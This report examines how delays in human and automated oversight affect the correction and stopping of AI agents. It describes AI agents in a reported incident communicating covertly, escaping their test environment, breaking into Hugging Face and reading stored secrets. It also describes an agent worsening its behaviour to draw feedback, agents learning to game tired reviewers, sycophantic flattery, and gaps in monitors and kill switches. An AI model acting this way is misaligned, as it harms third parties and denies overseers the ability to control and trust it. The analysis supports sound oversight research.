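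A fast judge can partly make up for low accuracy by judging repeatedly. If each verdict is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of 13 verdicts is right about 77% of the time. An AI judge could deliver 13 verdicts long before a person finished reading. But repeated verdicts from one model tend to share the same errors, and if they were all wrong about the same proposals, the majority would still be right only 60% of the time. Repeated judging reduces random errors but not the systematic ones that a model in training learns to exploit.

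Whether to wait for the slower judgement depends on how much of the available time it takes. Suppose a team has ten weeks to work on one of two proposals, and only work on the better one has any value. If the team follows an AI judge that is right 60% of the time, it can expect six useful weeks. If it waits for people who are right 77% of the time, it can expect 0.77 times the weeks that remain. Waiting is better only if the people answer within about 2.2 weeks, or 22% of the time available.

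In the two-speed arrangement, the team can start on the AI judge's choice and switch if the people disagree. If the people need two weeks, the team can expect 2 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.77, or about 7.4 useful weeks, compared with 6.2 if it waits for them and 6 if it relies on the AI judge throughout. This assumes that switching loses no time. For the first two weeks, there is a 40% chance that the team is working on the wrong proposal, which is a tolerable risk for a research plan but not for an irreversible decision.

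## Experiments: people who steer, teach and manage under delay

A person who corrects a system is part of the feedback loop, so delay changes the person's behaviour as well as the system's. Researchers have measured this with delays from a few hundredths of a second to several weeks. People often work out for themselves how to cope with delays of seconds, but they tend to overcorrect when delays last weeks.

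### Steering with a lag

In *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems*, MacKenzie and Ware (1993) asked eight people to move a cursor to a target and click on it. Their software delayed the cursor's response to each mouse movement by a set time.

| Lag (milliseconds) | Average movement time (milliseconds) | Missed targets |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 911 | 3.6% |
| 25 | 934 | 3.6% |
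| 75 | 1,059 | 4.9% |
| 225 | 1,493 | 11.3% |

The longest lag, less than a quarter of a second, added 582 milliseconds to the average movement. One explanation is that people approach a target in several small movements, each correcting the last, and the lag holds up every one of them. Smaller and more distant targets need more corrections. The researchers therefore measured difficulty as log₂(distance/width + 1), and the formula that best fitted their results was

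time = 230 + (169 + lag) × difficulty,

with times in milliseconds. Difficulty ranged from about 1.6 to 6. At those extremes, a lag of 225 milliseconds adds about 0.4 seconds for the easiest target and 1.4 seconds for the hardest.

Ware and Balakrishnan, in *Reaching for objects in VR displays*, found the same multiplying effect when the system was slow to track people's hands as they reached for virtual objects. Slow head tracking mattered much less. Delay therefore does the most harm when it affects the signal people use to correct their aim.

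### Moving and waiting

People change their method when delays are longer. In the 1960s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how operators on Earth might control robot arms in space. *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) found that most operators adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy on their own. They made a movement without feedback, waited for the screen to show the result, and then made the next one.

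Waiting to see the full effect of each movement before making the next keeps the loop stable. An operator who steers continuously can overcorrect by acting before the effects of earlier corrections are visible. If each movement removes 80% of the remaining error, an arm that starts 30 centimetres from its target is 6 centimetres away after one movement, 1.2 after two and 0.24 after three, however long the delay.

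Waiting for delayed feedback makes remote manipulation much slower. In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) had three students stack blocks, move pegs and fit plates over pegs with a robot arm that they watched on television. He delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by running one videotape through two recorders. All three students made a move and then waited to see the result, although nobody had suggested it, and the tasks took about ten times as long as without delay. Each wait lasted slightly longer than the delay, so a task with 12 waits took at least 42 seconds.

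The delay also made it harder to judge depth from the flat picture. Without a delay, the students managed by moving the arm rapidly back and forth around the right position, but they couldn't do this with one. Sometimes they pressed the arm against the table without noticing, and then wasted several rounds of moving and waiting before they found out why it was stuck. They also had trouble holding the arm still because their breathing moved the controls, so Black recommended a brake to lock it during each wait.

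Pennington (1983), in *A Rate-Controlled Teleoperator Task With Simulated Transport Delays*, found that people began alternating between moving and waiting once the delay reached a quarter of a second. With delays of up to two seconds, the time they needed to align a probe with a hole rose in proportion to the delay, but their accuracy did not change. MacKenzie and Ware's subjects, whose longest lag was just under a quarter of a second, kept trying to anticipate the cursor, and their error rate tripled. The instructions may explain part of the difference, since Pennington told his subjects that accuracy mattered more than speed.

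People can also lose the strategy under time pressure. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study related to remote surgery, imposed a pace and a time limit to stop subjects from moving and pausing, as they had begun to do in early trials.

Moving and waiting works only if the situation stays much the same during the wait. If each movement removes 80% of the error but the remaining 20% grows fivefold before the next movement, the operator makes no progress. An error that doubles every two seconds grows fivefold in less than five seconds. The strategy therefore suits a robot arm, which stays where the operator leaves it, better than a remotely driven car, which keeps going. An AI agent is like the arm only if someone can pause it.

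The method also suits slow corrections. The developer whose surveys on excess refusals took 30 days could make one large change, wait for surveys that reflect it, and then make the next. If each change removed 80% of the excess, the excess would shrink by a factor of five about every 30 days, compared with 2.7 for the best constant daily adjustment that avoided overshoot. The developer would need to know roughly how strongly each change works.

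### Teaching an agent in real time

A person who teaches an agent by praising and scolding it can't make it wait after every action. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a training method that instead allows for the teacher's reaction time. The teacher watches the agent and presses a button for good or bad behaviour. The agent learns from these presses to predict how the teacher would rate each action in each situation. In the original version, it takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

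By the time the teacher presses the button, the agent has moved on to other actions. TAMER therefore divides each reward among recent actions according to a probability distribution of human response times. Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019) explain in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* that an action's share is the probability that the teacher was responding to something that happened during that action.

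Suppose an agent acts five times a second, and the teacher presses the button just as one action ends. The table shows how TAMER would divide the reward with an assumed uniform distribution of response times from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and with a much wider one.

| When the action took place (seconds before the press) | Share, assuming 0.2–0.8 seconds | Share, assuming 0–2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0% | 10% |
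| 0.2–0.4 | 33% | 10% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 33% | 10% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 33% | 10% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0% | 10% |
| 1.0–1.2 | 0% | 10% |

With the narrower range, if the teacher takes half a second to respond, the right action gets a third of the reward. The actions around it get the rest, but those actions vary, so over many rewards the right action stands out. If the teacher takes 1.1 seconds, the right action gets nothing and three later actions share the reward. More feedback won't correct this, since every press repeats the mistake. If the agent usually drives forward after a good turn, it will learn that the teacher likes driving forward. The wider range avoids that error but gives the right action only a tenth of each reward, so learning is slower.

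The delay matters more when the agent acts quickly. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) trained a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. With a trainer's response time between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, feedback could refer to any of about 18 actions. For an agent that acts once every three seconds, it could refer to at most two.

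MacGlashan and colleagues also found that people judged a dog's actions against what they had come to expect of it, a problem that no correction for response time can solve. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain squares, and to rate each step from −50 to 50. The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds, different groups saw it behave badly, acceptably or well. In the third, every dog took the same acceptable but indirect route. People who had seen bad behaviour rated the first step of that route 9.8 on average, compared with −18.3 for those who had seen acceptable behaviour and −10.8 for those who had seen good behaviour.

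A late rating can have the wrong sign if the teacher rates each action by comparing it with the agent's current behaviour. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3 points. While the agent is still choosing the worst action, the teacher gives the middle one +1. Once the agent has learned the best action, the teacher would give the middle one −1. If the earlier +1 arrives only then, it pushes the agent back towards a worse action. Unlike an automatic checker's verdict, a person's rating may be correct only for the version of the system that the person was watching.

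The researchers built this finding into a training method called COACH, which treats feedback as a comment on how an action compares with the agent's current behaviour. TAMER treats feedback as a fixed rating of the action, which can make even prompt praise harmful. In one test, the researchers gave a robot many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, and they rewarded it once. That reward was weaker than the earlier ones, so TAMER lowered its rating for staying still, and the robot drove off.

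*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) reports that people in several TAMER studies gave plenty of feedback early in training and very little later. They may have been tired or had less to correct. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, the agent deliberately behaved worse whenever feedback became less frequent. This drew more feedback, but the agent ended up performing worse.

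### Managing stock over weeks

Managers could in principle move and wait as well, but experiments suggest they rarely do. John Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989) analyses a board game in which four players run a beer supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they decide how much to order from the next player up the chain, and deliveries arrive about four weeks later. Every case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and every case a player owes to a customer costs a dollar. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight from the fifth week on.

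That single change caused large swings. Players ran short of beer, ordered heavily and later had far too much. The average cost across 11 teams was $2,028, about ten times the $204 that a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings achieved in simulation.

Sterman fitted an equation to each player's orders to find the cause. A sensible player subtracts the beer already on order from the amount still needed, but on average the players gave beer on order only about a third of the weight it should have had. Suppose a player is 12 cases short and each week orders enough to close the gap as he sees it. If he counts everything on order, he orders 12 cases once. If he ignores what is on order, he orders 12 cases a week and has ordered 48 by the time the first delivery arrives. If he gives it a third of its proper weight, he has ordered about 29 by then. The real players tried to close only about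 a quarter of the perceived gap each week, which reduced the overshoot, but the swings in each player's orders became swings in the next player's demand.

In a second experiment that Sterman published the same year, people working alone managed investment in a simulated economy. Most also turned a single rise in demand into long cycles of shortage and excess, so poor coordination between players can't be the whole explanation.

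Later experiments tested remedies. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information* (2006), Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue told players in advance how customer demand would vary, but orders still swung more widely at each step up the supply chain. Showing players one another's stock levels reduced the swings but did not remove them. In *Learning, Communication, and the Bullwhip Effect* (2006), Diana Wu and Elena Katok found that training improved players' understanding but helped the supply chain only if they could also talk and plan together.

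A company that corrects an AI system can make the same mistake. If a change to the model takes a month to affect the number of complaints about flattery, three teams may each make the full correction in that month, and the combined correction will be three times as strong as needed. A shared record of recent corrections would let each team allow for the others' changes.

### Reviewing an AI agent's work

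People in all these experiments cared about the result, even when they misjudged it. But reviewers worn down by hundreds of harmless requests may stop examining them.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, published in August 2026, argues that hasty review can become a feedback loop. A tired reviewer quickly approves plans that read well. If the developer counts approvals as successes and trains on them, the agent learns to write confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers then examine them even less closely. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval isn't a reliable sign of good work.

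An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose reviewers approve every sound plan, but alert reviewers also approve 20% of flawed plans and tired ones approve 80%. Fixing a flaw then raises a plan's chance of approval by 80 percentage points with alert reviewers, but by only 20 with tired ones. If a smoother summary could also raise a flawed plan's chance by 20 points with tired reviewers, training on their approvals would reward the summary as much as the fix.

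The evidence supports parts of this loop. The paper cites studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, and others in which users preferred and trusted models that flattered them. Experienced programmers who supervised coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. But the paper reports no experiment of its own, and it calls the full loop "potential". It remains a conjecture that training on approvals from tired reviewers makes agents harder to review, and so makes reviewers worse.

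Part of the problem may also be something other than fatigue. The paper cites a 2017 study of alerts in medical software by Jessica Ancker and colleagues. Clinicians became less likely to accept reminders the more they received for the same patient visit, especially if many were repeats. The researchers found no sign that clinicians grew less responsive to a new alert over time. If reviewers of AI agents behave similarly, removing repetitive requests may help more than shortening shifts.

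Slowing reviewers down can improve their decisions. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had people make decisions about food with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice, wait for it or ask for it. As a group, they followed wrong advice less often than people who received advice immediately with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, so a company that judges designs by user satisfaction might remove the pause that reduces these errors.

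Companies can check whether reviewers who approve actions quickly are still catching errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. If a reviewer handles 500 actions a day and 1 in 100 contains a planted error, two days provide ten tests. The alert reviewer from the earlier example would catch about eight and the tired one about two, so the company could usually tell them apart within a week.

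## Records: how quickly AI companies review and stop their systems

AI companies have published more about how fast they review their agents than about how many errors their reviewers catch. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given a few figures for the agents their own staff use, but these cover different parts of the oversight latency and can't be compared directly.

| Step | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Published time |
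|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, monitoring of coding agents | The session ends | An automated monitor has read it | Within 30 minutes |
| OpenAI, response to an alert | Staff receive the alert | They dismiss it or pause the agent | 30 minutes expected |
| OpenAI, halting a research job | Someone decides to stop it | The model's output ends | Within 35 seconds |
| Anthropic, human review | The agent produces the transcript | A person has reviewed it | Almost always within a week |

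The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026. Pistillo and colleagues collected the other three from company documents, including OpenAI's March 2026 description of its monitoring and Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic also says reviews take only a few days when a model is newly deployed.

OpenAI starts two of its time measurements after some of the delay has already passed. If an agent does something harmful in the first hour of a 12-hour session, a monitor that reviews the session within 30 minutes of its end may flag the action 11.5 hours after it happened. The 35-second figure excludes the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do about it.

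Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose that companies report one figure, time-to-review-and-patch, to the US government. It is the time from the agent's action until people have adequately dealt with the problem. This is the sum of the three lags from the first section, so it is close to what this report calls oversight latency. The government could treat a sudden rise as a sign that reviewers can no longer keep up.

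### Two and a half hours for one run

OpenAI's run of 20 September 2026, in which an agent reached an outside chatbot, is the best-documented example. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives slightly more exact times than Pistillo and colleagues do, and counts the two and a half hours from the alert:

| Lag | Time | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From behaviour to alert | about 12 minutes | 7% |
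| From alert to a person's acknowledgement | 3 minutes | 2% |
| From acknowledgement to the end of the run | about 2 hours 27 minutes | 91% |

Even if the monitor had sent its alert instantly, the run would have lasted two and a half hours instead of 2 hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff eventually ended it by hand. An agent that takes 20 actions a minute, like the one in the first section, would have taken about 2,900 actions between the acknowledgement and the stop.

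OpenAI announced Control Room about seven weeks later. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how it works:

1. A monitor, or a person, sends Control Room the identifier of the job to be stopped.
2. The job has to request more output from the model in order to continue.
3. The software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if Control Room has marked it as stopped.

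The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software keeps a temporary copy of each job's permission, which can be slightly out of date. OpenAI is trying to remove this remaining delay. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. The system covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on its most advanced models, while services for customers have separate shutdown procedures.

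How much Control Room would have helped in September depends on how staff spent the 2 hours and 27 minutes. If they decided to stop the run as soon as they acknowledged the alert, Control Room would have let them end it after about 16 minutes, a tenth of the actual time. If they took two hours to decide, it could have saved at most 27 minutes. OpenAI's published times don't separate the time staff spent deciding from the time they spent stopping the run.

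Ending the run did not correct the model either. OpenAI abandoned the model, writing that it would not resume training "this particular model". That shortens the last part of the latency, because nobody has to retrain the model, but it also discards whatever useful things the model had learned.

### Stopping without waiting for a person

The other way to shorten the longest lag is to let software make the decision. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has got online, the training job stops automatically, without anyone having to read an alert first.

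Anthropic intervenes even earlier in its own tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to break out of a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Irreversible actions need to be judged before they cause harm, and the classifier does this for the ones it recognises. Ending the task also matters because, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, most blocking monitors stop only a single action, so the agent can keep looking for another way to do the same thing. Monitors that end tasks more readily would prevent this, but they would also interrupt more legitimate work.

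OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that works on its own for hours or days. The monitor looks at the whole sequence of actions, because each step can seem acceptable when the sequence isn't. It can pause the session and prompt the user to review it, and the user can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI tested it by rerunning a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The first version was deliberately cautious, and the company has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

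Asking users to check flagged sessions adds a lot of reviewing capacity. Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand. Pausing at every flag would therefore interrupt only a small share of sessions, but still about 100,000 a week. If each check takes a user two minutes, the total is about 3,300 hours a week, the work of 83 full-time reviewers. That is a small burden when divided among everyone who uses agents. But users want their tasks finished, so they have a reason to click "continue" without looking closely.

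Outside the company, the delay can depend on how a customer's software connects to the model. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, explains that the monitor reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works, and can stop the conversation if it finds a problem. Automatic stopping works only with connections that let the system recognise a new request as part of the same conversation. With some others, the monitor can send an alert but can't stop the agent, which continues until the customer acts. If an alert arrives on Friday evening and the customer doesn't read it until Monday, the agent could keep working all weekend. Requests through Chat Completions, a widely used interface, don't get this monitoring, although other safety checks still apply.

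OpenAI stresses that a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions, but an automatic stop halts the agent as if that review had already found a problem. This is reasonable when a mistaken stop wastes a few minutes and a missed problem could do lasting damage. It is much less reasonable when the agent is halfway through moving a customer's database.

### Flags that nobody reviews

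Anthropic's figure of a week applies only to the transcripts that people review. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform. People review about 50 of them, or 1 in 2,000, and never review the rest. At that rate, reviewing all of one week's flagged transcripts would take 2,000 weeks, or about 38 years.

Other AI systems first filter and summarise the flags and pass on those that seem most important, so the reviewers' 50 cases are not a random sample. Many of the remaining flags are presumably false alarms, but whether reviewers see the serious cases depends on the filter. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps.

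Suppose 20 of a week's 100,000 flags concern serious faults, and the filter passes 16 of them to human reviewers, who review them all within the week. The company can truthfully report that reviews almost always happen within a week, even though the other four faults never reach a person. The median delay for all 20 is less than a week, but the average is infinite because four are never reviewed. A more informative figure would be the share of serious faults that people review within a given time, which here is 80% after a week and still 80% after a year.

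A company can't calculate that share from its own records, because it doesn't know about the faults it missed. It could estimate the share by planting errors, as suggested earlier for testing individual reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting them throughout the agents' work, to test the monitors and the people together. US airports test their staff similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray screens. The company would know when each error appeared, so the same test could also measure latency. Apollo Research has tested automated monitors at OpenAI and Anthropic with planted failures, but nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers behind them. The test would probably overstate the reviewers' performance somewhat, since people look more carefully when they suspect a test.

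The filter does have one clear benefit. It keeps the number of cases that reach people within what they can handle, and so prevents a queue. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows why this matters. In the simplest model, cases arrive at random, reviews vary randomly in length, and one team handles cases in order of arrival. If the team can review c cases a week and a cases arrive, the average time from arrival to the end of the review is

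1/(c − a) weeks,

provided that a is smaller than c. The time depends on the team's spare capacity, so it rises steeply as that capacity runs out. For a team that can review 50 cases a week, spread evenly over the week, the formula gives:

| Cases arriving per week | Share of capacity used | Average time to a finished review |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 7 hours |
| 40 | 80% | 17 hours |
| 45 | 90% | 1.4 days |
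| 49 | 98% | 1 week |
| 49.9 | 99.8% | 10 weeks |
| 50 or more | 100% or more | grows without limit |

Increasing the load from 25 to 40 cases a week adds ten hours to the average time a case takes, while increasing it from 49 to 49.9 adds nine weeks. Some cases take much longer than average. In this model, the share that takes more than a week is e^(−(c − a)), where c − a is the team's spare weekly capacity. To finish 99% of its reviews within a week, a team therefore needs spare capacity of at least 4.6 cases. That limits it to about 45 cases a week and leaves its reviewers with nothing to review about a tenth of the time. If a manager treats that time as waste and fills it with more cases, the team will miss its 99% target.

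### When 5,000 flags arrive at once

The surge of 5,000 flags in the first section took 100 weeks to clear at 50 reviews a week, with the reviewers doing nothing else. If 45 ordinary cases also arrive each week, only five reviews a week are left for the backlog, and clearing it takes 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years.

Extra staff would be unusually valuable here. Doubling the team's capacity to 100 reviews a week would leave 55 for the backlog instead of five, cutting the time needed to clear it from 1,000 weeks to 91. With ten times its original capacity, the team would need 11 weeks. To clear the backlog within one week, it would have to work about a hundred times as fast as usual.

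A company may not need to clear a backlog of 5,000 flags. If one fault caused most of them, reviewers can find that out from a sample. Suppose they pick 50 flags at random, a normal week's work, and all 50 have the same cause. They can then be 95% confident that at least 94% of the 5,000 do. The company can fix that cause, or stop every job affected by it, without reading the other 4,950.

Sampling is much worse at finding rare faults than common ones. If ten of the 5,000 flags concern a different, more serious fault, a random sample of 50 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. To find such faults, reviewers need a filter that puts the most serious flags first. If 50 flags are serious and the filter ranks 40 of them at the top, people will see those 40 within the first week. The other ten will be scattered through the backlog and may wait months or years for review.

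The most effective response is to stop the agents first and review afterwards. A review queue is dangerous mainly because the agents keep working and producing more flags while they wait. Once they have stopped, a long queue delays the company but does little further harm. OpenAI did this after the September run, when it paused training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models.

### What waiting costs

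Companies are reluctant to pause their agents because the agents already spend so much time waiting. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic finding that "Claude sessions amount to around 80% idly waiting for human input". The finding comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own workforce. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) instead reports that waiting for human input accounts for 80% of the delays in sessions. In that case, the agents might not be idle most of the time. In a blog post about the study, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein takes the finding to mean that agents spend more time waiting for people than working, which fits Pistillo and colleagues' wording better.

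If sessions really are idle 80% of the time, companies have a strong incentive to remove people from the process. Halving the waiting time would let an agent finish its work 1.7 times as fast, and halving it again would make it 2.5 times as fast. Eliminating the wait would make it five times as fast but leave no person in the process. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies towards this last step.

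But the 80% does not measure how much oversight slows the work, because an agent that has finished a task and is waiting for the next one also counts as waiting for human input. Much of the idle time may reflect how many agents each person runs. Suppose an agent works for seven and a half minutes between questions, and a person needs two minutes to answer each one. That person can keep up with four agents. With 20 agents, the person needs 40 minutes to answer one question from each, so each agent is idle 81% of the time even though the person never stops answering. The extra agents add little to the total work done, but they raise the wait for each answer from two minutes to more than half an hour.

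In that case, idle agents may not matter much. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent also does no harm while it waits. It is a more serious problem when people hurry through the questions and accept whatever the agent suggests. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour.

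It is becoming impossible for employees to read everything their agents produce. By August 2026, agents that work interactively with Anthropic's staff were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that non-technical employees would need half the working week to read all their agents' output. If the output doubled and people read no faster, it would take the whole week. Employees have responded by building tools to keep track of their agents and by spending more time monitoring them. They therefore check summaries and warning signs instead of the work itself, and a fault that appears in neither can go unnoticed for as long as the agent runs.

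### Deadlines set by law

Governments also oversee the companies, but with a longer delay. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, allows 72 hours. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for these reports, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

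These deadlines are far too long for a report to stop an agent. One that takes 20 actions a minute would take 86,400 in 72 hours and 432,000 in 15 days. A report can still help officials warn other companies, demand changes or write better rules, so it is more like the week-long review in the first section, which improves what happens next.

The reporting period also starts only when the company learns of the incident or has good reason to believe one has happened, so the laws don't limit how long an incident can go unnoticed. According to a letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, an incident in April 2026 went undetected for roughly three months. If a 15-day deadline had applied, a report could have arrived about three and a half months after the event and still have been on time.

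Voluntary disclosure has sometimes been quicker. OpenAI published its report on the September run five days after the event, well within California's limit for reportable incidents but outside New York's. The company had introduced its scheme for such disclosures only that month. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months, so some cases may have been months old when the public learned of them.

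OpenAI's legal obligations vary between models. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, applies risk assessments to models released to the public, but to models used inside the company only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The September run took place during training, before any release.

Some US politicians want the government to be able to stop a system as well as hear about it. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. A rival Senate bill would leave control of the kill switch with the companies, but one senator blocked it in September. That month, California's governor told state officials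 to work toward a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works.

A company could carry out a government's order only after it had noticed and reported the problem, and officials had understood the report and decided to act. Stan also reports experts' doubts about whether the company could carry out the order. The data centres that run large models are spread around the world and built so that no single failure can take them offline, and the company that made a model may not control all of them.

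## Records: incidents in which the judgement came late

A kill switch helps only if someone decides to use it in time. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff investigated an alert about agents moving through the company's research network during a cybersecurity test and concluded that they didn't need to stop the test. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face.

### Hugging Face: early signals, late understanding

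Most of the agents were supposed to work alone, without open internet access. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes how the agents used an internal service, meant for installing software, to leave each other messages and later to get online.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message, asking for a missing file | |
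| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | One team noticed messages and forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the service | Investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service | Took it offline and closed the known gaps |
| 7–8 July | Got online again and set up a new message board | Resumed the tests on 7 July |
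| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | Received an alert and began stopping the test |
| 20 July | | Recognised the link to Hugging Face |

OpenAI took 69 days from the first message to recognise that its own agents were behind the break-in. One of its teams had seen some of this behaviour after about 14 days, so roughly 80% of the delay came after that.

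The team in late May had seen the messages and the internet access, and the responders on 27 June knew that agents were using a message board to move through the network. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or what it meant. The review on 27 June was quick but reached the wrong conclusion. That can be worse than a slow review, because staff treat the case as settled, whereas an alert waiting in a queue remains open.

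In early July, OpenAI removed the shared password, blocked the routes it knew about and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the messages. These repairs did not change the agents' behaviour, and within about a day of the restart, agents had found another way onto the internet.

By then, training had probably strengthened the behaviour. OpenAI later found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their environment, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the start of training for a new, "highly persistent" model to 11 June, 16 days after the internal team's observation. If OpenAI had closed the message board in those 16 days, the new model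 could not have learned from messages earlier agents had left there. It might still have learned to communicate in other ways, since OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together.

The break-in moved much faster than the response. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face could replace the stolen passwords but not undo the copying. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* puts the total at about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or nearly 300 an hour.

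Hugging Face stopped the agents before OpenAI knew the agents were its own. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that an AI system that sorts the company's security alerts spotted the attack, which had spread over a weekend. The company then used AI agents to analyse the attack records in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first had refused because their safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so it switched to a model on its own computers. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

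OpenAI's alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, but staff did not begin stopping the test until 17:37. During those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a machine outside their test environment. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts, staff would have paused the test at about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

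That would still have been eight days too late for Hugging Face. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This may be optimistic for future incidents, because OpenAI used this one to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour. Staff had also received an alert two weeks before the break-in and decided not to act. The new rule, which makes pausing the default when staff are unsure, may therefore matter more than alerting them sooner.

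OpenAI has not fully explained why staff let the test continue in June. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its blog post says they "should have". *OpenAI offers straight-laced postmortem* criticises the technical report for leaving out the employees' reasoning. METR's outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), doesn't fill this gap. It focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, so what we know about the signals in May and June comes largely from OpenAI.

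### GPT-4o: quick ratings and slow satisfaction

OpenAI corrected an earlier fault much faster. According to Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. It had withdrawn the update by 29 April because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Some of the answers could have been dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that ChatGPT praised hunger when someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for encouragement.

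In its first account, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape the model's behaviour. It said that for the GPT-4o update it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user can rate an answer in seconds, but the rating mainly shows whether that answer pleased them. It may take weeks to learn whether the assistant serves them well.

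Suppose 75% of users give a flattering answer a thumbs-up, compared with 70% for a franker one. After a month, 55% of the users who received flattering answers still use the assistant, compared with 60% of those who received frank ones. A popular assistant could very quickly collect 10,000 ratings of each version, enough to show that users rate flattery higher, but the difference in retention takes a month to appear. In that time, a company that updates its model every week would release four more versions.

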